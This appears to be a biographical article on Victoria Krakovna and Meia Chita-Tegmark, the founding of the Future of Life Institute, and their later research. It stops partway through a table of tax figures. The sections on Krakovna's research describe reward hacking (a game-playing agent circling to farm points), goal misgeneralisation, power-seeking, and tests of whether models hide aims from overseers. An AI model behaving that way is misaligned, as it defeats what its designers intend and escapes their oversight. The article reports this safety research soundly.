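# Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark at the Future of Life Institute

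## Who are the two founders, and how did they come to start FLI?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence. Five people founded it in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT); Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype; and two graduate students in the Boston area, Victoria Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. FLI spent $22,410 in its first year and paid no salaries, according to its tax returns in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. In March 2023 it published the open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In 2025 it spent about $46 million, more than half of it on grants to other charities, according to its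 *Finances* page.

FLI's founders came together over existential risks, which could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future. Advanced AI concerned them most, and they hoped to reduce that risk by promoting AI safety research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. According to Tegmark, government agencies were funding almost none of this research in 2014.

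Much of the early interest in the subject came from the rationality community, a network of people who want to reason more clearly and who often worry about AI. Its centre is LessWrong, a blog and forum that the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky started in March 2009, according to the EA Forum's entry on the site. Krakovna belonged to the community's Boston branch before FLI existed.

### Krakovna before FLI

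Krakovna's first name also appears as Viktoriya, and she goes by Vika online. At the start of 2014 she was about 25 and working towards a doctorate in statistics at Harvard. As a high-school student in Canada, she spent her summers and spare time on competition mathematics and won a silver medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Krakovna missed the company of the mathematics camps she attended as a teenager. In an autobiographical comment on LessWrong, she described the camps as a place where it was acceptable to care about something enough to work on it all day, and her undergraduate years as a time of confusion and chasing tasks set by others. A week-long "rationality minicamp" in the summer of 2011 gave her the feeling of the camps again, this time among adults with real problems to solve. The minicamp was a forerunner of the workshops run by the Center for Applied Rationality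 (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques.

Krakovna moved to Boston for her doctorate that autumn and spent time with people she had met at the workshop. She had given little thought to AI safety before 2011, but conversations in Boston led her to take the danger more seriously, according to a collection of alumni profiles by CFAR (2017). The change was probably gradual. In an undated comment from her early time on LessWrong, she said she was one of the members who cared much less about "friendly AI", the forum's name for AI that is safe for humanity, than about building rationality skills.

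A visit to a group house of rationalists in New York left her "ridiculously envious", and at a Boston meetup she proposed starting one there. In the summer of 2013 the group found a seven-bedroom apartment in Somerville, near Harvard and MIT, which they named Citadel and moved into that September. The residents held weekly sessions on goals and habits, hosted LessWrong meetups, put up visitors from out of town, and rewarded one another's good deeds with shiny gems from a shared supply.

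Tegmark later wrote that Krakovna founded the Citadel and that it housed about a dozen young idealists. CFAR, however, credits a group with starting it and names another resident, Jim Babcock, among those who made the decision. Krakovna made the proposal at the meetup, so "founder" is fair if it means one of several. A few months after moving in, she wrote of "a house of six", though the household may have grown later.

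Tallinn and Tegmark visited the Citadel in the autumn of 2013, and Krakovna met them there for the first time.

### Chita-Tegmark before FLI

Chita-Tegmark, who appears as Mihaela in some of FLI's tax returns, was a graduate student at Boston University with a background in psychology, and was married to Tegmark. In a copy from about 2018, Wikipedia's *Future of Life Institute* introduced her only by her university and her marriage.

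Far less is on record about how Chita-Tegmark came to the subject than about how Krakovna did. Her own account is one paragraph in a short interview on the Future of Life Institute's *Meia Chita-Tegmark* page, from her later years as a postdoctoral scholar at Tufts University. She credited her husband with getting her "on fire" about how intelligence works, biological or artificial, and with making her enthusiastic about activism. It took her longer to work out what she could contribute. She was the only one in the founding group with a social-science background, and for some time she saw this as an obstacle to doing anything useful, but she later came to see it as a perspective the others lacked.

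According to CFAR, though Chita-Tegmark does not mention it, she, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn attended its workshop in March 2013 and got to know the Boston rationalists that autumn. By the time the planning of FLI began, she had spent most of a year around people who took existential risk seriously, and she, Tegmark, Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre already wanted to do more about it.

### Tegmark's account of the founding

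The fullest account of how FLI began is the epilogue of Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017). Tegmark is also a founder and is married to Chita-Tegmark. He wrote the epilogue three years after the events, in high spirits, on a flight home from FLI's second AI conference, with Chita-Tegmark asleep in the next seat.

Tegmark's New Year's resolution for 2014 was not to complain about anything without first thinking seriously about what he could do about it. He spent that January touring for his first book, *Our Mathematical Universe*, and during the tour he and Chita-Tegmark brainstormed about a nonprofit that would help humanity manage its technology wisely.

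The name came out of these conversations. Chita-Tegmark insisted on something positive, as far as possible from a "Doom & Gloom Institute". Oxford already had a Future of Humanity Institute, so the couple settled on the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark also liked for being more inclusive. Tegmark is the only founder who has described these private discussions about the name, and Chita-Tegmark did not bring it up in her interview. His account is somewhat more credible because he gave her the credit rather than himself.

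On 22 January the tour reached Santa Cruz, where the couple had dinner with Aguirre and persuaded him to join. He was an old friend, and he and Tegmark already ran another nonprofit together, the Foundational Questions Institute, which gives grants for physics research.

A week later, in London, Tegmark visited DeepMind, the AI company that Google had just bought for about $650 million, and left with a gut feeling that its plan to "solve intelligence" could work. The next evening he explained the idea for FLI to Tallinn over Skype. Within an hour, Tegmark recalled, Tallinn had agreed to fund it with up to $100,000 a year.

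The day after that call, Tegmark went to the Science Museum. The exhibits on machines and the human mind made him wonder whether people were making themselves obsolete, and he left in tears. He was also convinced that the team needed one more founder to lead a group of idealistic young volunteers, and he thought Krakovna was "the logical choice". Five days later she came to dinner at the couple's home, and they told her their plans. "Before we'd finished the sushi, FLI had been born," he wrote. He gave no date for the dinner, but counting forward from 22 January puts it in early February.

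The group spent the following months holding volunteer meetings at the couple's house, incorporating the new organisation, recruiting an advisory board and setting up a website. On 23 May the five founders celebrated the incorporation, again with sushi, and a photograph in the book shows them at the table.

The public launch was the next evening, Saturday 24 May, at 7 p.m. in an MIT auditorium. The actor Alan Alda moderated a discussion of the benefits and risks of future technology. The panelists were the geneticists George Church and Ting Wu, the economist Andrew McAfee, the physicist and Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek, and Tallinn, the only founder on the panel, who spoke about the long-term prospects of AI (Tegmark, 2014, *FLI launch event @ MIT*).

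The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also helped to found, confirmed this outline when it reported the launch on 31 May in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014). It said the institute had five founding members and quoted its mission, which began "To catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life".

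### What the other accounts add

Krakovna announced FLI on LessWrong shortly after the launch, almost three years before Tegmark's epilogue. The two accounts agree on the essentials. She wrote that Tegmark had "spearheaded" the institute and listed the same four co-founders, herself last. She explained its purpose in more local terms than he did, writing that the founders wanted a hub on the US East Coast for people who cared about existential risk. She presented FLI as a sister organisation to CSER, the Oxford institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. When a reader asked how FLI would differ from these, she said it would do less research and more outreach, since it had many volunteers and good connections at Harvard and MIT.

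A reply under her post supports one part of Tegmark's story. A commenter from MIRI recalled that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark visited during the book tour, and that Tegmark said he was thinking of spending more time on existential risk and asked how he could help. The couple were evidently looking together for a project that winter.

In her post, Krakovna thanked two people for seed funding, Tallinn and Matt Wage. Tegmark did not mention Wage in his book's account of the founding. FLI's tax return for 2014 shows $201,329 in contributions, about twice the most that Tallinn had offered. If he gave no more than that, half or more of the first year's income came from other people.

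The accounts differ more on how much the rationality community contributed. In *Life 3.0*, the couple have the idea and Krakovna is the last to join the founding team. In CFAR's version, the community comes in earlier. Tegmark, Tallinn and Chita-Tegmark met the Boston rationalists in the autumn of 2013, and meeting them "helped crystallize" the plan for an organisation in which volunteers would supply many of the ideas and do much of the work. Krakovna told CFAR that without this community FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, although some of its founders would most likely have started some project against existential risk anyway.

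CFAR had a reason to tell the story this way, since it published the profiles to demonstrate its influence. But Tegmark supported its account. "CFAR was instrumental in the birth of the Future of Life Institute," he told the organisation, noting that four of the five founders had attended its workshops. Yet the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, which he published the same year, describes the founding without mentioning CFAR. Its account is therefore selective, written for general readers who had no reason to care about a workshop in 2013. It explains well enough how the couple recruited the others, but is less reliable on where the idea of a volunteer organisation came from. Krakovna and her housemates probably deserve more credit for that idea than a reader of the book would give them.

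In a short interview on the Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna* page, Krakovna traced her path from the rationality community to a conviction that the long-term future and AI safety mattered, "which also led to co-founding FLI". She doesn't mention Tegmark in her answer, while Chita-Tegmark begins hers with him. Neither woman describes the founding itself in these interviews, so Tegmark is the only source for the scenes in Santa Cruz and at the couple's home, though nothing in the other accounts contradicts him.

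### March or May 2014?

Sources disagree about the month in which FLI began. CFAR and Wikipedia both give March 2014, but they are not independent sources, because Wikipedia's article now cites CFAR's page for the date. FLI's *Our history* page gives May, listing the founding and the MIT launch in a single entry. Krakovna's announcement also gives May.

Sources disagree about when FLI was founded mostly because they count different events. The launch and the dinner to celebrate incorporation were both in May. By Tegmark's chronology, the founders agreed to start the organisation in early February, but no source dates FLI from then. CFAR gives March without explaining what happened that month.

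FLI is a Pennsylvania corporation, although it began in the Boston area. Its articles of incorporation would give an exact date, which could settle part of this. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 gives only the year, 2014, in its note on legal status. The photograph of 23 May does not establish the filing date, because people can celebrate a filing on the day or weeks later. A filing in March would reconcile all the accounts, with agreement in February, incorporation in March, and a party and public launch in May, but this is a guess. The safe statement is that the five founders formed FLI in the first months of 2014 and launched it on 24 May.

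## What did Krakovna do for FLI, and how did she move into AI safety research?

FLI ran almost entirely on unpaid work in 2014 and 2015. Volunteers did most of it and Krakovna coordinated them, according to FLI's *About us* page. Tegmark had wanted a fifth founder for this job. Krakovna did it alongside her doctorate at Harvard, and the people she met through it drew her from statistics towards machine learning.

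### Running FLI with volunteers

Projects began at brainstorming meetings that Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark hosted at their house. Tegmark recalled in *Life 3.0* that dozens of students, professors and other local people came. In her 2014 LessWrong post announcing FLI, Krakovna described a mix of scientists, researchers and rationalists discussing current and possible projects. Smaller groups met separately to work on particular projects. Advisory board members who lived nearby joined the meetings, and some of the others helped remotely.

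Tegmark wrote that the "top-rated ideas" became projects. He did not explain who rated them or how, and Krakovna did not mention a rating, so it may have been just a show of hands. He said the first project was an opinion article about AI that he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Volunteers could propose such an article, but it drew attention because of who signed it, so the founders' contacts probably mattered as much as the meetings in the early months.

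Krakovna's announcement was partly a recruiting notice. She asked readers near Boston to contact her directly and invited everyone else to send suggestions for projects, talks, collaborations or research questions to an "idea bank". She warned that FLI could act on only a fraction of them, but she wanted a large pool to choose from. When a reader pointed out that FLI's "Get Involved" page listed only donations, she agreed, and the page soon listed volunteering too. Projects then in preparation included better Wikipedia coverage of existential risk and a gathering of AI researchers to develop safety guidelines. The gathering evidently grew into the Puerto Rico conference of January 2015.

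FLI spent $2.9 million in 2015, 89% of it on grants for AI safety research, according to its annual report, *Making a Difference* (2016). It spent nothing on fundraising and almost nothing on administration because unpaid directors and volunteers did nearly all of that work. Tegmark, FLI's president, presented these low costs to donors as a reason to give.

FLI also relied heavily on a few people's spare time. The report profiles Richard Mallah, who had a full-time job at the company Cambridge Semantics. In one year he went to nearly a dozen AI conferences and workshops, helped organise some of them, won thousands of supporters for FLI's open letters and wrote the most popular article on its website.

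### Was FLI only promoting other people's conclusions?

Krakovna explained that FLI favoured outreach over research because it divided the work with its sister organisations. MIRI focused on technical research, and in its mid-2014 plan it explicitly left public outreach and strategic research to FLI and two British institutes, CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute. Of these three, FLI put the most weight on outreach.

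One reader concluded that FLI promoted other organisations' conclusions and did no research of its own, and asked whether those conclusions should be questioned. The reader thought there ought to be some debate between four closely connected organisations working on existential risk. Krakovna asked what they might be expected to disagree about. The reader had no particular dispute in mind, but doubted that intelligent outsiders would reach exactly MIRI's views, and asked whether FLI would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on something significant. The thread contains no answer from Krakovna.

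She gave a fuller answer to another reader, who suggested that FLI could pursue research that MIRI had passed over. She wrote that a young organisation should not narrow its scope too early, and that FLI was interested in strategic questions that might complement MIRI's technical work.

The first reader had a point, because research that complements MIRI's does little to test whether MIRI is right, and in 2014 FLI had no other research to show. FLI's grants the following year were a better answer than anything Krakovna wrote in the thread, because they funded many approaches, including some that owed little to MIRI. Two projects at MIRI received $299,310 between them, while Russell's project at Berkeley alone received $342,727 and Percy Liang's at Stanford received $255,160. Other grants went to work on autonomous weapons, employment and the ethics of AI research.

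When asked why the actor Morgan Freeman sat on a scientific advisory board, Krakovna said that he was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach, and that Tegmark already had connections with him.

### Checking more than 8,000 signatures

On 11 January 2015, a week after the Puerto Rico conference, FLI publicised an open letter calling for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Jesse Galef wrote the notice for FLI's website, *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (2015). Elon Musk tweeted a link the same day, and the letter soon had over 8,000 signatures. FLI put the total for the year at 8,600.

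Tegmark thought that with leading AI researchers among the letter's signatories, critics could no longer easily dismiss concern about AI safety as ignorance. Obvious fake signatures would have taken away that advantage, and some newspapers were already illustrating the story with murderous robots. Pranksters signed as "HAL 9000", "Terminator", "Skynet" and "Sarah Jeanette Connor", all names from films about machines that turn on people.

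Krakovna and another volunteer, János Krámár, helped organise a team of checkers. Tegmark named three of its members: Galef, Eric Gastfriend and Revathi Vinoth Kumar. They worked in shifts across time zones. When Kumar went to bed in India, she handed over to Gastfriend in Boston, where it was ten and a half hours earlier.

FLI's *AI Open Letter Signatories* (2016) page describes how the organization checks signatures. Each signature goes through email verification and filters for spam and duplicates, and then a member of a vetting team reviews it. An email check can show that someone controls an address but not that they are the professor named on the form, so FLI marks a signature as "verified" only after direct contact with the signatory or a public statement by that person. FLI may have written this description after 2015, and the first volunteers may have used a simpler process.

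Two more letters followed in 2015. One against offensive autonomous weapons drew over 21,000 signatures, and one on the digital economy drew about 1,050. Together with the earlier letter, they drew more than 30,000. According to Tegmark, the brigade also checked the later letters. Krámár was still involved two years later. His *Author* page at the Future of Life Institute includes the signatory lists for both the 2015 letter and the Asilomar AI Principles of January 2017.

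In its annual report, FLI thanked 14 people as its core team and volunteers, including Galef, Gastfriend, Krámár and Mallah. It also thanked James Babcock, presumably the Jim Babcock who helped start the Citadel. The Future of Life Institute's *Past Volunteers* page has 11 names. Kumar is missing from both lists, so FLI had more helpers than either list shows. A few of them later took on larger tasks. Lucas Perry read a stack of published reports on AI to collect material for the Asilomar principles, and Krámár wrote an AI safety paper with Krakovna.

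### From FLI events to DeepMind

Krakovna's own work for FLI in 2015 was mostly with researchers. According to Ariel Conn's *2015* (2015), a review of FLI's year, she arranged two dinners in the San Francisco Bay Area where winners of FLI grants met other researchers to discuss promising directions in machine learning safety. Russell took questions at one of them. She and Aguirre held a similar dinner on biotechnology, which many of the area's synthetic biologists attended. In December she helped Mallah and Conn organise a symposium on the social effects of machine learning at NIPS, a leading conference in the field. She also spoke at an Effective Altruism conference at Google and gave interviews to *Popular Science* and *Boston Magazine*, among others.

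Krakovna also wrote for FLI, whose *Author* page for her lists 25 posts and 19 newsletters, the latest item dated June 2019.

Krakovna's doctorate started between statistics and machine learning. She said in her interview for the Future of Life Institute that organising the events let her meet AI researchers and learn about the latest progress, and that this moved her thesis towards machine learning. She ended up working on interpretability, which means making it possible for people to understand how a system reaches its results. After finishing her doctorate, she joined the safety team at the London company DeepMind.

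She gave no dates for either step, but her publications narrow them down. In May 2017 she and four others published *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, which MIRI (2017) described in its June newsletter as the work of researchers at the Australian National University and DeepMind. She was therefore almost certainly at DeepMind by that spring, and most likely finished her doctorate in 2016.

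The move changed the subject of Krakovna's research. dblp, a computer science bibliography, lists only two papers by her from before 2017, neither about AI safety. One, from 2010, was about storing certain mathematical structures compactly. Krámár was a co-author, and the two had worked together for years before they recruited people to check signatures.

Krakovna liked DeepMind because she could watch AI progress up close and didn't have to teach or apply for grants. But she was studying systems that did not exist yet, and she said her work "could be very important or it could be absolutely useless". She sometimes envied colleagues with more tangible problems.

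### Specification gaming

Krakovna discussed badly stated goals in her FLI talks and later in her research. In *AI risk*, slides she presented as FLI's co-founder, Krakovna (2014) summed up the danger as "competence, not malice". The risks she listed included systems that take unintended shortcuts and systems that set "omitted variables to extreme values". If a designer asks a delivery robot only for speed, the safety of passers-by is an omitted variable, and the robot may give up any amount of it for a little more speed.

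Specification gaming happens when an AI system meets the letter of its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. In 2018 Krakovna published a list of examples that other researchers had reported, and she kept adding to it. One of the best known comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. OpenAI trained a system to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn reward. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, so OpenAI used the score as the reward and assumed that a system with a high score would race well. Instead, the system circled in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but scored about 20% more than human players.

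The training had worked, and the system was good at raising its score, but the score was a poor substitute for what the designers wanted. A long list of such cases from many laboratories suggests that designers regularly fail to specify what they want, whereas a single case would look like a curiosity.

Krakovna's 2017 paper on corrupted rewards dealt with a related problem, in which a system receives the wrong reward, for example because of a faulty sensor. The same year, she and seven colleagues published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of small simulated worlds for testing whether a system behaves safely.

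### Penalising side effects

Designers can't list everything a system should leave alone. A robot that has to cross a room needs to avoid the vase, the cat and the laptop cable, and no instruction will mention them all. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, proposed a general penalty for closing off options. The system receives its reward for the task, minus a penalty:

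total reward = task reward − β × penalty

The number β sets how much the penalty counts. To work out the penalty, one compares the actual situation with a baseline, which is the situation that would exist if the system had done nothing:

penalty = (1/N) × Σ max(0, R(baseline, s) − R(actual, s))

N is the number of possible situations, and the sum runs over each of them, s. In the simplest version, R is 1 if the system can still reach s and 0 if it can't, so the penalty is the share of situations that the system could have reached from the baseline but no longer can. In the full version, R is between 0 and 1, and it is smaller the longer the system takes to reach s. Opening up new options adds nothing to the penalty, because the formula counts only losses.

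Suppose a robot must carry a parcel from the left of a room to the right, with a vase in the direct path. There are four possible situations, since the robot is on the left or the right and the vase is whole or broken. If the robot does nothing, it stays on the left with a whole vase and can still reach all four. If it drives straight through, it breaks the vase and can then reach only the two situations with a broken vase. It has lost two of the four, so the penalty is 0.5. If it goes round the vase, it loses none, and the penalty is 0.

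Suppose the delivery is worth 1 by the direct path and 0.9 by the slower detour, and the penalty applies once, at the end. Without a penalty, the robot takes the direct path and breaks the vase. With β at 1, the direct path is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so the robot takes the detour without having been told about the vase. With β at 0.1, the direct path is worth 0.95, and the robot breaks the vase. If β is too high, a robot may avoid useful work that causes any permanent change, so the designer still has to judge how large β should be.

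If the baseline were the starting situation, the robot would be penalized for every irreversible thing that other people did. If someone sat down to eat a meal, for example, the robot could avoid a penalty by taking the plate away. Comparing with inaction removes that incentive, because the person would have eaten the meal anyway. In 2019 Krakovna and the same colleagues published a "stepwise" version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment.

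A bigger difficulty is that the formula needs a list of all possible situations and a way to tell which ones the system can reach. That is practical in a toy world of a few dozen squares, but not in a house or on the internet. Krakovna's next paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), instead proposed rewarding the system for staying able to do other tasks that someone might give it later. It was her last paper with side effects in the title. The methods are now mainly of historical interest, but the problem of harm that nobody thought to forbid remains.

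### Her work from 2022 to 2026

Krakovna's later papers follow the field's shift towards large models trained on text. In 2022 she co-authored *Goal Misgeneralization*, about systems that learn the wrong goal even though their designers specified the right one. For instance, a system trained with a guide who always knew the way may learn to follow the guide, and keep following when the guide is wrong. This limits what a better specification can achieve. Krakovna has written on LessWrong that in her talks she often explains the danger from AI as a combination of specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, which together could produce systems that seek power against people's wishes. Her 2023 paper with Krámár, *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, is about the last step in that argument.

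At DeepMind she also surveyed the alignment team, which works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, about how much its members agreed with well-known arguments for pessimism about AI. This was close to what the LessWrong reader had asked for in 2014. She hoped other groups would run the same survey. A few people asked for her template, but as far as she could tell none of them used it.

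In April 2025 DeepMind researchers published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long paper on how they think developers should guard against severe harm from AI that matches human abilities across most tasks. It sets out defences against deliberate misuse by people and against misalignment, in which the system itself acts against its developers' intentions. Krakovna is one of its 30 authors, and the author list does not show which parts she wrote. Her contribution is clearer in the papers on side effects, where she was the first of four or five authors.

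Krakovna also works on testing whether AI models, including Google's Gemini, hide aims from the people in charge of them. As of September 2026, she still described herself on LessWrong as a research scientist at DeepMind and a co-founder of FLI. Her posts there included a short course on AI safety from DeepMind's alignment team.

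## What did Chita-Tegmark do for FLI?

Chita-Tegmark helped organise FLI's first two AI conferences and, with her husband, Max Tegmark, hosted the meetings where its early projects began. Krakovna coordinated the volunteers, but Chita-Tegmark had no comparable job, and no account of these years credits her with running her own project. Most of the detail comes from the epilogue of *Life 3.0*, where Tegmark used "we" sometimes for the couple and sometimes for the whole team, so the passages where he named her are better evidence of what she did herself.

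### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI held its first conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 5 January 2015. It brought people building AI in universities and companies together with experts in economics, law and ethics. The goal, according to *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015), was to identify research that could increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Tegmark wanted researchers to stop arguing about how worried to be and agree on projects they could start at once.

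The Future of Life Institute listed seven local organisers on its conference page: Chita-Tegmark, Tegmark, Aguirre, Krakovna, János Krámár, Richard Mallah and Susan Young. This confirms her role without relying on Tegmark's memory, but it doesn't show how the seven divided the work. Tegmark telephoned many AI researchers himself, and he credited Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey, Krámár and Mallah with helping to turn ideas from around the world into a list of research priorities. He did not describe Chita-Tegmark's share of the preparation.

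Few outsiders could have filled this gap. FLI kept journalists away from the conference because Tegmark thought the press exaggerated disagreements about AI. FLI also forbade participants to reveal who had said what.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

FLI hoped that the conference would persuade someone to pay for AI safety research. Tegmark had approached Elon Musk, the head of SpaceX, after Musk tweeted in August 2014 that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Musk agreed to join FLI's advisory board and consider funding a research programme.

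Musk nearly withdrew on 27 December, a week before the conference. He worried that a safety programme could give a false sense of security, with reckless researchers carrying on while paying lip service to safety. Tegmark argued by phone that AI safety needed to become a normal part of AI research, with many more people working on it. Musk then emailed an offer of $5 million over three years, and suggested in the same email making it $10 million.

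Chita-Tegmark and Tegmark met Musk in their hotel room in Puerto Rico, where he approved the detailed plans for the grants. By Tegmark's account, she was touched by how openly Musk talked about his personal life, and he enjoyed her elaborate answer when he asked how the couple had met. Tegmark did not mention what she said about the grants, or whether she had helped to plan them. There is no evidence that she negotiated the gift, which Musk had offered several days earlier.

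Musk announced the donation on the evening of 4 January without naming the amount, because SpaceX did not want publicity about him just before a rocket launch. Chita-Tegmark was in the audience, holding Krakovna's hand under the table. She later told her husband that her pulse had "reached the stratosphere".

FLI opened applications later that month. About 300 teams asked for roughly $100 million in total, and a panel of AI professors and other researchers chose 37 of them. The Open Philanthropy Project, a Californian charity, added money to Musk's gift so that FLI could make more grants. Tegmark credited the speed of the process to himself and Aguirre, who had spent a decade running similar competitions for physicists. He did not name Chita-Tegmark in his account of the selection.

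### Compiling the Asilomar principles

Her role is clearer in FLI's second AI conference, held at Asilomar in California in January 2017. FLI wanted to find out what the participants agreed on, which led to the Asilomar AI Principles, 23 short statements about how people should develop and use AI.

Many people worked on the text before the conference began. In an effort that Aguirre started, the FLI team took opinions from the reports that Lucas Perry had read, grouped similar ones into a list and cut the bureaucratic language. A month before the meeting, FLI sent the list to the participants, then revised it heavily in response to their comments. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the principles that interested them most and proposed changes, new principles and competing versions of old ones. FLI then surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle and kept only those with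 at least 90% support.

Chita-Tegmark helped turn the groups' comments into a list that people could vote on, which had to be done within a few days. Tegmark wrote that "Anthony, Meia and I" cut short their sleep and lunch breaks to compile everything in time for the next step. This is the most specific description of her work for FLI in his book. The compiling was more than clerical work, since whoever merges suggestions has some influence over the wording that people vote on. Her training in psychology would have been useful for the survey, but Tegmark did not say who designed it.

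Under the 90% rule, just over a tenth of the attendees could block a principle. Tegmark lost some of his own favourites this way, while others received more than 97% support. Such a rule favours statements that are hard to oppose, and Tegmark admitted that some of the principles sound about as controversial as praising peace and motherhood. He tested them by looking at what they rule out. One principle requires planning for catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact, so anyone who accepts it can't also call research on those risks a waste of time. That was a real concession from AI researchers in 2017, but FLI had invited the attendees, so their agreement did not show what the whole field thought.

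More than a thousand AI researchers had signed the principles by the time Tegmark finished his book. In August 2018, California adopted legislation supporting them, according to the Future of Life Institute.

### Her own view of her contribution

In her interview for the Future of Life Institute, Chita-Tegmark didn't mention either conference. She talked about being the only founder trained in social science, which she had at first seen as an obstacle. Her biography in *The Future of AI* (2015), the Institute's attendee list for Puerto Rico, fits this memory. It gives her background as "education and philosophy" and describes her research on autism without connecting it to AI. Her biography at the Institute now begins with "psychology and social sciences".

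She did not explain in the interview what this perspective changed at FLI. The best clue is her dislike of gloom. She had insisted on a positive name for the institute, and Tegmark wrote that she often reminded him how many films and books about the future are dystopian. He used her point to argue that people need to imagine futures they want as well as ones they fear. Both stories come from her husband, but the interview supports them. Asked what she disliked about her work, she said it was "often gloomy", and that she hoped one day to study people with exceptional talents or experiences, such as extreme altruists, and to research a case where technology made something good even better instead of only fixing a problem.

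She advised women entering the field to be brave, because "we can't let it be shaped by men alone". She said people and their psychology made her both hopeful about the future and very pessimistic.

Chita-Tegmark wrote at least one article about FLI's work, a *Huffington Post* piece on a workshop that FLI organised at Google on 29 June 2015, according to FLI's *2015 a year in review*. She also commented on a full draft of *Life 3.0*. She later spoke publicly as a co-founder of FLI, and the University of Colorado listed her among its speakers for 2021.

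### From children to robots

Chita-Tegmark built her academic career separately from FLI. She has a master's degree in education from Harvard and a doctorate in developmental psychology from Boston University, according to her speaker biography for WISE, an education summit in Qatar. As a graduate student she studied attention and language in children with autism, and then how children cooperate and make strategic decisions. This included how aggressive behaviour affects the way children play economic games, according to her Boston University profile.

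By 2019 Chita-Tegmark was at Tufts University, near Boston, in the Human-Robot Interaction Laboratory, which studies how people and robots work together. She was still studying how people judge and treat one another, but now with a robot involved.

In *Effects of Assistive Robot Behavior on Impressions of Patient Psychological Attributes* (2019), Chita-Tegmark, Ackerman and Scheutz tested whether a care robot can change what other people think of its patient. Such impressions can affect treatment. In an earlier experiment they cited, doctors were almost three times as likely to recommend intensive care for an imaginary patient described as upbeat and courageous as for one described as sad and discouraged.

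They recruited 199 people online and excluded 11 who failed a check that they had read the story. The other 188 read a short conversation in which a health worker asks a patient's robot for a progress report. For 95 of them, the robot talked about the patient's needs and choices. For the other 93, it talked about how closely the patient had followed the plan for medication and exercise. The participants then rated ten statements about the patient, such as "I feel the patient is disorganized and careless", from 0 to 4. The researchers reversed the scores for negative statements and averaged all ten, so a higher number meant a better impression.

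People who read the first kind of report thought better of the patient. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand such experiments. These readers also rated the robot as more emotionally intelligent. The researchers then repeated the test with 254 people and stories about weight loss, learning and job training, and found similar effects.

The paper concludes that robots could improve relationships between people. The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the content of a report affects what readers think of the person in it. No group read the same report from a nurse, so the robot may not have mattered. The participants were also members of the public reading about an imaginary robot, and they made no decisions about anyone's care.

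### Can a questionnaire measure trust in a robot?

Researchers often measure trust in robots with questionnaires, some of which include qualities people normally judge in one another, such as benevolence. Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues asked in *Can you trust your trust measure?* (2021) whether such items make sense to the people answering them. Alongside the usual rating scale, they let some participants mark an item as not applicable to the robot in question or to robots in general.

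Participants used both options, especially for items about the social side of trust. What they marked as not applicable to robots in general depended on the context. A belief about all robots should not change with the situation in which someone is asked about it, so the researchers took this as a sign that people's ideas of what robots are like are fragile.

The average trust score did not differ to a statistically significant degree between people who had the extra options and people who had to give a rating every time. This is reassuring for anyone who needs only the average, although there could still be a small difference. The result also doesn't show that everyone understood the questions in the same way. For example, of two people who think that no robot can be benevolent, one might give the lowest rating and the other might choose the middle of the scale. Their answers would look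 like different levels of trust, even though both had rejected the question.

### Does her research connect with FLI's concerns?

Chita-Tegmark has not drawn the connection herself in her Future of Life Institute interview or in these papers. In the interview, she discussed her thinking about existential risk at FLI alongside her research on disorders that affect social life and technologies that could help. The similarity she described was that both subjects were gloomy.

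Her work on emotional attachment to robots comes closest to a warning about technology. *An Attachment Framework for Human-Robot Interaction* (Rabb, Law and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, placed people's bonds with robots on a spectrum from weak to strong attachment. *Examining attachment to robots* (Law, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2022) recommended rethinking these relationships so that people could keep the benefits of attachment while limiting the harm. That harm falls on individuals who depend too much on a machine, whereas she and the other founders started FLI because of risks to all of humanity.

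The 2022 article is her most recent readily traceable paper, though there may be later ones. Her current academic post is uncertain. According to her Future of Life Institute biography, she does research in the Tufts laboratory, but she is not among the eight people on the Tufts HRI Lab's *Our Team* page. She may have left, or have a looser affiliation that the laboratory does not list.

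## How did their roles change once FLI had staff and money?

Krakovna and Chita-Tegmark have been directors of FLI since 2014, but their roles diverged as it became rich. Chita-Tegmark was treasurer when the money arrived, and FLI paid her for a time. Krakovna went from board secretary to ordinary director, and in every year up to 2024 for which FLI reported her pay, it was zero.

### Titles and pay from 2014 to 2024

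The main evidence is Form 990, the public tax return that most US nonprofits file each year. It lists the directors' titles, average weekly hours and pay. This table uses ProPublica's summaries of FLI's returns, with amounts in millions of dollars unless marked otherwise.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Salaries | Chita-Tegmark | Krakovna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
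| 2015 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
| 2016 | 3.3 | 2.7 | 0 | Treasurer, unpaid | Secretary, unpaid |
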